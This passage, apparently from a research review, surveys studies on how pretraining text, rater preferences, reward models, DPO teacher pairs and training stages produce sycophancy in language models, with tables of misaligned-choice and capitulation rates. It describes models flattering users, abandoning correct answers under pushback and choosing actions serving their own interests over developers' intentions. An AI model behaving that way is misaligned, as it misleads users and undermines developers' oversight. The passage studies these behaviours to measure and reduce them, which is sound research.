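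Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text to test whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in it. They trained four models that differed only in this text. The first model's data were unfiltered. For the second, they deleted most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent beings, and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total the same. For the other two, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehave in one model's documents and behave well in the other's.

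They then asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and similar risks. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios taken from articles but not those taken from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, meaning those that served the AI's own interests against its developers' intentions:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
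|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, so that text seems to be one cause of the misaligned choices. The filter also deleted accounts of AI systems behaving well, so it is less clear which part of the text matters. The remaining 31% need not have another cause, because there were only two options and a model with no preference would choose the misaligned one half of the time.

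Adding documents about misbehaving AI had little effect, but the unfiltered text already contained plenty of similar material. Adding them to the filtered text would be a clean test. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, but the success of this remedy doesn't show what caused the original choices. Filtering alone had lowered the rate by 14 points, but it made little difference when Tice and colleagues combined it with these documents, although the rate had little room to fall from 9%.

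All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI now also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behavior may make it easier for later training to suppress. When they added such documents only toward the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices could persist through SFT and preference training.

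The researchers could train each version only once, and their error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not across training runs. Chance differences between runs could therefore explain the gap between 45% and 51%, but are much less likely to explain the gap between 45% and 9%.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy may come from preference data as well as pretraining text. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its assistants, and found that agreement with the user helped predict which reply raters preferred. The effect was modest, as none of the 23 features they tested changed a reply's chance of selection by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies.

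Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select replies and to train a model. As they optimized more strongly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by giving it a conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers. Replies selected with this version were more truthful than those selected with the ordinary reward model.

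*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper by researchers at Meta, suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often justified. The researchers had a language model grade how agreeable the replies were in three preference datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

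In HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 points for users' valid factual claims but only 3.4 for their invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Chatbot Arena voters were less discerning and favored the more agreeable reply to invalid claims of this kind by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

The two analyses are compatible. Sharma and colleagues estimated the appeal of agreement while holding truthfulness and other features constant, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted the comparisons by whether the user was right. The Meta researchers point out that raters who reward agreement because the user is right may still teach a model to agree with users in general. Neither group retrained a model on judgments with the preference for agreement removed, so neither analysis can show how much of a model's sycophancy depends on that preference.

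### When optimizing a reward increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when a reward will make a model more sycophantic. Consider one prompt that contains a false claim. Suppose the starting model agrees with the claim with probability p and corrects it with probability 1 − p. As before, preference training ideally multiplies each reply's probability by exp(β · r) and then rescales. Let m₁ be the average multiplier among the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the average among its correcting replies. The result follows in three steps:

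1. Before rescaling, the agreeing replies have a total weight of p · m₁ and the correcting replies (1 − p) · m₀.
2. After rescaling, the probability of agreement is p′ = p · m₁ / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].
3. Subtracting p gives the change: p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, provided that the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects. More generally, the condition is that agreement and the multiplier have a positive covariance across the starting model's replies, meaning that agreeing replies tend to get larger multipliers. When optimization is weak, agreement increases if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can raise m₁ above m₀ even if correcting replies have the higher average reward.

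The starting model affects the result through the factor p(1 − p). If m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 1, a model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time ends up agreeing 75% of the time, while one that starts at 2% rises only to about 6%.

The same reward can also increase agreement in one starting model and decrease it in another, because m₁ and m₀ are averages over the replies each model tends to give. Suppose the reward multiplies warm agreement by 4, blunt agreement by 1 and any correction by 2. Two models each agree half of the time, but 80% of the first model's agreement is warm, compared with 20% of the second's. For the first model, m₁ is 3.4, so agreement rises from 50% to 63%. For the second, m₁ is 1.6, so agreement falls to 44%.

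The reward and the starting model are therefore joint causes of the increase, which requires both a reward that favors agreement and some existing agreement to build on. They need not be joint causes of the final rate of agreement, because a model that agreed half of the time before preference training would still agree half of the time without that training.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. The reward model can learn which kind of reply to favor only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If it can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, its average reward will be higher for agreement when the raters' log-odds of choosing agreement are positive on average, which a majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where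 it is dangerously wrong. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), so the average reward will be higher for correction. Counts of how often raters prefer the agreeable reply, like those from Meta, can therefore be misleading about which kind of reply the reward model will favor.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreeing with users over correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

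They then generated several replies to each prompt with a model trained with SFT and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The replies used to classify the prompts came from a different model, so this is an independent test of the prediction. It tests how the reward affects behavior, but not how the raters affect the reward.

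Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the starting model the same. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with another language model as the judge, using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the values emphasized. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

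Shapira and colleagues also calculate how large their proposed penalty for agreeing with a false claim should be. If m₁ exceeds m₀, it is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀),

and otherwise it is zero. The penalty reduces the average multiplier for agreeing replies from m₁ to m₀, so agreement stays at the starting model's rate. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of preference training the least. They did not test it, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and it leaves any sycophancy from earlier stages in place.

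### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that became more sycophantic during preference training, although the data contained almost no pairs in which raters preferred the sycophantic reply. Deleting such pairs, as all of this suggests doing, would therefore remove very little. The researchers measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, abandoned correct answers when the user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, the form of preference training that uses pairs of replies directly.

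In about half of the 260,000 DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the assistant wrongly giving in. The preferred replies were no more agreeable than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

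Blank and colleagues think the sycophancy came from the difference between the teachers. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO in effect fits a reward to the pairs, and the reward that best explains these pairs is high for anything the larger model is more likely to write than the smaller one, including giving in to an objection, which no pair shows. If they are right, the reward can favor giving in, as the theory of Shapira and colleagues requires, even though no one preferred an agreeable reply.

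Swapping the labels provides strong evidence that the choice of preferred teacher affects how often the model gives in. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from these two teachers, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they used the same replies but labeled the smaller model's as preferred. They also trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. However, larger teachers were often more sycophantic and also differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so some other difference may have caused part of the effect.

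Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by filtering the training data. They recorded how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then looked for the pairs whose replies differed in the same direction. Deleting up to 60,000 of these pairs had little effect, although in earlier work the same method had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63% after deleting 30,000 examples. In training on random samples, sycophancy grew with the size of the sample, and about 75,000 of the pairs from the two teachers were enough to reach the level of the full dataset. Filtering failed because the dataset contained far more pairs than were needed, and no particular pair was necessary.

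A search for sycophantic content would therefore not have flagged this dataset as a problem, and deleting whatever it found would not have reduced the model's sycophancy. Developers could instead choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or select replies from a large pool of models, which led to less sycophancy in these experiments.

The training method mattered too. Six other methods that contrast preferred with rejected replies raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase. Changing either the teachers or the method removed most of the effect, so the two may be joint causes.

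The evidence only partly supports that claim. If several changes each weaken a behavior, the factors they alter are not fully redundant. But the same pattern would appear whether each factor contributed separately or the factors were successive steps on one causal path. Swapping the labels also did more than remove a factor, since it pushed the rate well below the 12% where DPO began. And if the preferred replies have some effect without any contrast, the contrast isn't strictly necessary. To measure how the two factors combine, researchers would have to train with neither, with each alone and with both.

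### When removing data changes nothing

Suppose a developer deletes every flattering reply from the SFT data, retrains the model and finds that it flatters users as often as before. This shows that the deleted replies were not necessary for that amount of flattery, given the rest of the data and the training method. That result is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the deletion is worth making.

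The replies may still have had an influence. Near-copies may have survived the removal, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, or the remaining data may carry the same signal in a form that nobody would recognize as flattery. Preference training may produce the same amount of flattery whatever the model learned before. The effect may also be too small to detect. If the rate varies across training runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, which could easily hide an effect of 4 points.

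To test these possibilities, the developer can repeat the training several times or compare the models before preference training. Deleting more broadly until the behavior weakens would reveal redundancy. The developer can also add the deleted replies to data that contain nothing similar. Deleting and adding data can give very different results. Blank and colleagues found that deleting 60,000 pairs from the full set barely changed the model, while 75,000 pairs on their own were enough to produce the whole effect.

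## Comparing sycophancy across the training stages of open models

Few developers publish their training data, and retraining a model without part of it is expensive. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage. Researchers can run the same sycophancy test on the pretrained, supervised fine-tuned (SFT), preference-trained and final checkpoints, then attribute each change in score to the training stage between consecutive checkpoints. This costs little because it requires no training.

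### Early measurements of base models

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that preference training teaches models to agree because raters somewhat favor agreement. If a model already agrees with users before raters judge its replies, that agreement must have another cause. The first researchers to look at base models disagreed about whether they are already sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues summarize three early results. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. Sycophancy grew with model size, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it further. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Perez's test about opinions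 on language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. Those models were at most very slightly sycophantic, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

### Three tests on three open models

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each stage of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers have published their post-training recipes and data.

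- Rebuttals: the model answers math and medical questions, and a user argues for a different answer. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- Opinions: a user describes their background and views, then asks a question with two possible answers. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- Advice: a language model judges whether replies validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable assumption. The score averages four such rates.

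The table gives the scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic:

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
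| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that most of it arises in pretraining and SFT.

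The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes sycophancy that the base model already had. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scored 85% as high as the final model, but the base model already scored 77% as high. OLMo 3 gained 8.0 points during SFT, 2.2 during preference training and 11.7 during the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, for a total of 21.9. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between the base and preference-trained checkpoints, and more than a third of that gain (7.2 points) came during preference training.

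The nine comparisons also come from only three training recipes. Three of the four increases are from OLMo 3, one on each test, so preference training seems to have made OLMo 3 somewhat more sycophantic in general and had mixed effects on the other two models.

Large changes can also cancel out in an average. The advice test includes posts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated these posters' feelings from 74% to 88%, but lowered the share that accepted their framing of the situation from 88% to 71%.

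SFT also affected the parts of the advice score differently. Between the base and SFT checkpoints, the share of replies to open-ended questions that validated the user's feelings rose from 37% to 81% in SmolLM3, from 47% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 44% to 65% in Tülu 3. The same judge found validation in only 19% of replies written by people. The base models already accepted an assumption built into the user's statement in 77% to 86% of replies, and SFT changed that share by no more than about five percentage points.

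Scores for base models need some caution because base models often fail to answer the question. Only 15–48% of the base models' replies to the advice prompts were coherent and relevant, and the base scores above exclude the rest. When Yang and colleagues asked for one-word verdicts on the Reddit posts, SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster 0.2% of the time and OLMo 3's did so 99.7% of the time. Neither figure measures sycophancy, because each model gave the same verdict on nearly every post.

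### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how much sycophancy each stage's data contains. As in the steering experiments, they first found a direction in the network's internal activity. Here it was the average difference in activity between giving the answer that agrees with the user and giving the other answer, across 450 opinion questions. They then ran samples of the training data through the final model and scored how far its activity pointed in that direction, with the average training example's score set to zero.

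SFT and preference data had similar average scores: 0.025 for both in SmolLM3, 0.052 and 0.066 in OLMo 3, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT data. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are exposed to sycophancy mostly during SFT, but they acknowledge that the scores do not establish causes.

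The scores are a doubtful measure of sycophancy in the data. The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of math problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain positive words like "glad" and to mention people by name, so the direction may partly reflect tone or subject matter. Adding the direction to the running network raised sycophancy by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale in SmolLM3 and 20.2 points in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, the ranking of the datasets also depended heavily on which checkpoint supplied the direction, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the rankings from the base and final models.

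Comparing averages is also a poor guide to preference training, because the model learns from the difference between two replies. In all three models, the preferred replies scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones. This gap is small, but if it is consistent, a preference dataset with a low average score could still push a model toward agreement.

### The model's lead and the push of a suggestion

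Yao and colleagues show another way that changes in answers can mislead. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They needed no judge because they read the probability of each option directly from the network, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

Let a be the model's own answer and b the option that the sentence names. If p₀ is the probability of an option without the sentence and p its probability with it, then

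lead = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)],

push = lead − log [p(a) / p(b)].

As before, b can become the new answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push that large does not guarantee that the model will answer b, because a third option may overtake both b and the original answer, but Yao and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

In an invented example, a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's answer 10% before the user makes a remark. Its lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two, is about 1.9. The user's remark reduces the lead by 2, so the model changes its answer. After further training, the model starts with 98% on its own answer and 0.1% on the user's, a lead of about 6.9. The same remark now reduces the lead by 4, but the model keeps its answer. A researcher who counts changed answers will report that training made the model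 less sycophantic, although the remark's effect on the lead has doubled.

In the real models, post-training (SFT and everything after it) multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The trained models followed the user's suggestion less often than their base models did, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. Yao and colleagues therefore divided each model's questions into fifths by the size of the lead and compared checkpoints at equal leads.

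### Deference in base models

Every base model moved toward the option the sentence named. Yao and colleagues also varied who made the claim and how strongly, and compared ten pairs of sentences, such as a professor's statement and a statement from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five pairs of base and released models and four sets of questions, the sentence that had the larger effect on the base model also had the larger effect on the released model in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference comes from pretraining, and that post-training mainly changes its strength.

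Much of this deference may be priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it shifted answers toward B at least half as much as the professor's statement did, and sometimes just as much. In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion raised the log-odds of the named option by only about one unit more than a bare mention did. Post-training increased this difference to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in models built on Llama 3.1. Base models also gave an unreliable stranger's claim about as much weight as a bare mention, and only the post-trained models gave it less. Base models therefore already deferred more to a professor or the user than to a bare mention, but in three families most of that difference came from post-training.

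Yao and colleagues think the early studies disagreed because they measured different behaviors. Perez and Wei measured agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, which base models show, whereas other researchers measured what happens when a user objects to an answer. This difference cannot explain the result for OpenAI's base models, because nostalgebraist used one of Perez's tests. On the same set of questions, the three base models in Yang and colleagues' study sided with the user 67%, 78% and 74% of the time. Model size does not seem to explain the result either, since a user's opinion shifted answers about as much in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as with 8 billion. OpenAI's base models may have been different, perhaps because of their training data.

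### Capitulation after pretraining

Yao and colleagues measured capitulation with an objection that gives no reason or alternative answer ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."). They could test only three base models because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter.

Those three mostly kept their correct answers. They abandoned almost none in the fifth of the questions with the largest leads and at most 20% in each of the other fifths, except that Qwen2.5 abandoned more in the two fifths with the smallest leads. Released models abandoned more than half of their least firmly held answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Released models abandoned between 6% and 52% even in the fifth with their most firmly held answers. One set of two-option questions was an exception, on which base models gave in more.

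The increase had already appeared after SFT. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the capitulation rate rose at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched to X on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several models switched almost as often when the correct answer had a large lead. OLMo-2 switched on all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining, whereas Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of its own. Yao and colleagues call it compliance when a model switches regardless of firmness, because a model that was weighing evidence should switch less often when it is more certain.

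### How much a model yields and on which questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tests 741 checkpoints from 30 models, 504 of them taken during pretraining. In each test, a user describes something they did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether it was wrong. The researchers write the model's first reply themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion, objects without giving an alternative, or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

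At the end of OLMo 3's first stage of pretraining, the model switched verdicts 46% of the time after the neutral remark, which applied no pressure. Huang and Cai therefore use that remark as a control and count only the additional switching that pressure causes as capitulation.

By this measure, most models already capitulated before post-training, but the behavior appeared at different points:

- In OLMo 3, switching due to an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining on selected data, when the developers introduced data containing instructions.
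- In K2-Horizon, capitulation was present at the first checkpoint tested and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints.
- In Apertus, it was 10 points at the end of pretraining and rose to 27 after SFT.

The typical change between the base and final checkpoints was 11 points, upward in some models and downward in others. The OLMo 3 result also shows that "pretraining" and "SFT" are not distinct categories of data. A base model may have learned to yield from instruction data that another developer would have used only in SFT.

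Two models can yield equally often but on different questions, so Huang and Cai also recorded how much pressure moved each of 240 answers. They then used each checkpoint's pattern to predict the final model's pattern. For each prediction, they calculated

I = 1 − (error with the checkpoint's pattern) / (error without it),

where both predictions also use the checkpoint's answers in the absence of pressure. If I is 0, the pattern adds no information about which questions the final model yields on, and if I is 1, it predicts them perfectly. The results were:

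| Checkpoint used for the prediction | I |
|---|---|
| Base model | median 0.03, at most 0.31 |
| The model's own SFT checkpoint (OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) | 0.39–0.89 |
| The model's own preference-trained checkpoint | 0.78–0.97 |
| Checkpoints of a different model trained from the same base (OLMo 3) | at most 0.23 |

In one case, two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base judged the peanut story. The opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of switching from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's Instruct model only from 49% to 60%. A model can therefore yield a similar amount before and after post-training, but on different questions.

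The high values for preference-trained checkpoints do not show that preference training caused most of the pattern. Preference training is the second-to-last stage in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes, so its checkpoint would resemble the final model even if preference training had changed nothing. The increase in I from the SFT checkpoint is more informative. It was large in OLMo 3 Instruct (0.53 to 0.92) but small in OLMo 3 Think (0.89 to 0.91), the version trained to reason at length.

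These results are useful for testing models even without a causal interpretation. Huang and Cai listed the 20% of questions on which the final Tülu 3 model with 70 billion parameters yielded most. The same list for its preference-trained checkpoint included 90% of those questions. The list for another model from the same base included 50%, and chance alone would give 20%. Tests on a related model are therefore a poor substitute for tests on an earlier version of the same model.

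### Why base models seem to give in so often in one study and so rarely in another

Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both tested the 8-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3.1. In Yang and colleagues' study, the model gave up correct answers after 59% of rebuttals. In Yao and colleagues' study, it gave up at most 20% of them in any fifth of the questions when the user objected.

Differences in the rebuttals account for much of the gap. Every rebuttal Yang and colleagues use names a particular wrong answer, and some add a claim of expertise, an invented justification or a citation to a paper that does not exist. In half of them, the user gives the wrong answer in a note before the question, in a fresh conversation, so the model has no earlier answer for the user to object to. These measure deference, which both groups find in base models. When Yao and colleagues had the user name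 a wrong alternative after the model's answer, the Llama base model changed its answer on about half of the questions, which is close to the 59% figure.

The prompts differed too. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:". Because base models continue text, this ending may make them more likely to give a different answer. Yao and colleagues used the chat format of the corresponding assistant.

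The scoring method probably raised the first figure further. Yang and colleagues asked for free-form answers and counted any incorrect second answer as giving in, even if it wasn't the one the user proposed. A base model that solves a math problem once may fail on the second attempt for reasons unrelated to the user. They report no neutral follow-up to show how often this happens, but the 46% that Huang and Cai found for an early OLMo 3 checkpoint suggests this could be common. Yao and colleagues had the model choose a letter, which leaves less room for accidental errors.

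Both groups also excluded some model output, which could affect the results for base models most. Yang and colleagues dropped questions if the model's first answer was off-topic, and cut replies off where the model started inventing a new question. Yao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model still answered with a letter. Base models that wander off the question may respond to pressure differently than those that stay on it, and neither study can show how.

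When the rebuttal scores of Yang and colleagues are separated by subject, the two studies look more compatible:

| Model | Math, base | Math, SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 66% | 37% | 66% | 86% |
| OLMo 3 | 77% | 47% | 84% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 | 55% | 28% | 61% | 80% |

On medical questions, all three models gave in more often after SFT than before, as Yao and colleagues would expect. The overall decline in sycophancy from base to SFT comes entirely from math, where the trained models may have been able to check their arithmetic or may have held their answers more firmly.

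Some of the disagreement remains. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Genadi and colleagues that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon answers about half the time after a bare challenge, so the lack of a named alternative cannot fully explain the low rates that Yao and colleagues found. Huang and Cai also found substantial capitulation in most base models, but they wrote the first verdict themselves, so a model may have abandoned a verdict it would never have given. Testing both kinds of rebuttal in both formats on the same base model would show how much each difference matters.

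The two studies agree more about preference training, which in both reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 and increased it in an OLMo model. The increase was much larger in Blank and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 (from 12% to 32%) than in Yang and colleagues' study (from 60.5% to 63.8%). Yang and colleagues' rebuttals may have been so effective after SFT that they could not reveal a growing weakness to milder objections. Whether preference training makes models give in seems to depend on the training recipe.

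### When a later stage adds nothing

SmolLM3 sided with the user on 91.8% of opinion questions both after SFT and after preference training. Because the model already agreed nearly all the time after SFT, the unchanged rate does not show how the same preference training would have affected a model that agreed less often.

When two training stages are redundant, comparing successive checkpoints attributes their whole effect to the earlier one. If SFT alone, preference training alone, and the two together would each raise agreement from 71% to 92%, the comparison attributes all 21 points to SFT only because it comes first.

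The scores from Yang and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. SmolLM3's developers took their preference data from the collection made for Tülu 3, and training on that collection raised Tülu 3's agreement from 84.8% to 92.0%. Most of the increase came from questions about philosophy, where agreement rose from 77% to 90%. SmolLM3 already agreed on 99% of the philosophy questions before preference training, so its agreement on them could hardly rise further.

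A ceiling effect can explain at most part of this result. If preference training had shifted SmolLM3's log-odds on each topic by as much as it shifted Tülu 3's, average agreement would have risen to about 95%. Instead, agreement rose by 1.5 points on language-processing research, fell by 1.3 points on politics and barely changed on philosophy. The checkpoints are consistent with two explanations. The earlier stages may have already taught SmolLM3 what the preference data would have taught it, or its preference training may have been less effective at producing agreement, since SmolLM3's developers used a different method, called APO, and their preference data included replies from other models.

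The changes between the base and SFT checkpoints may not come from SFT either. SmolLM3 went through mid-training on reasoning data between pretraining and SFT, and its agreement rose from 71.4% to 96.1% during that stage. SFT then lowered it to 91.8%. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would wrongly attribute a 20-point increase to SFT. On the rebuttal test, SmolLM3's capitulation score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% in mid-training and rose to 53.4% after SFT, so SFT appears to reduce capitulation if the mid-training checkpoint is left out. The mid-training checkpoint tends to write out its reasoning, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

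To find out whether preference training alone is sufficient, researchers would have to apply it to a model that has not yet learned to agree. They could start from the base model, or retrain the SFT checkpoint until it no longer agrees and then run the usual preference training. None of the three groups trained any models. The nearest public examples are five versions of OLMo 3 that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT or preference training. The base model's pattern of yielding predicted the final patterns of these versions much better than it does with the usual recipes, with values of I from 0.33 to 0.94 in Huang and Cai's tests. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone often leaves much of the base model's pattern in place, but it does not show what preference training alone would do.

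## Experiments that vary several causes at once

Comparing checkpoints shows what preference training adds after SFT, but not what it would do without SFT, because the usual recipe never includes that combination. In a factorial experiment, researchers choose several factors, usually with two settings each, such as present and absent. *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) points out that a full design requires testing every combination of settings. With two settings each, two factors need four tests and ten factors need 1,024.

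With two factors, the four results include a removal test and an addition test for each one. They also give the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

interaction = (both − second only) − (first only − neither).

The table adds the interaction to the earlier invented percentages of sycophantic replies:

| How the factors combine | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
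|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 35 | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Joint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 | +60 |
| Redundant | 5 | 65 | 65 | 65 | −60 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, but the interaction is different in each. Like the removal and addition tests, the interaction cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine four measurements instead of two. If the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an interaction calculated from one model per combination has a standard deviation of 6 points. Training three models per combination lowers this to about 3.5 points.

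### Rates or log-odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the log-odds of sycophancy are −3 with neither factor present, and each factor adds 5:

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Gain from adding one alone | Loss from removing one of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate | 4.7% | 88.1% | 99.9% | 83 points | 12 points |

The factors are additive in log-odds, with zero interaction, but nearly redundant in rates, with an interaction of about −71.5 points. Factors can also be additive in rates but interact in log-odds. Those in the first table, which take the rate from 5% to 35% to 65%, have an interaction of about −1.1 in log-odds.

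Rates and log-odds are both valid scales, but they suit different questions. A developer who wants to know how many users will receive a sycophantic reply after a repair needs rates. A researcher studying how training influences combine may prefer log-odds, because a reward adds to them in the formula for preference training. Anyone who reports an interaction should state which scale they used.

Some interactions appear on every scale. If the rate is 65% with either factor alone or with both, then adding the second factor to the first has no effect, and changing the scale cannot create one. Complete redundancy therefore reflects the factors themselves rather than the choice of scale. The same is true when two factors have an effect together but neither has one alone. It is hard to show that an effect is exactly zero, however. If the first factor already produces a rate of 99.9%, for example,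 the second can raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would be difficult to detect.

### Crossing pretrained models with instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a factorial design to test whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. A model shows one such bias, anchoring, if it recommends a larger budget share after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The study scores each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt and a loaded one.

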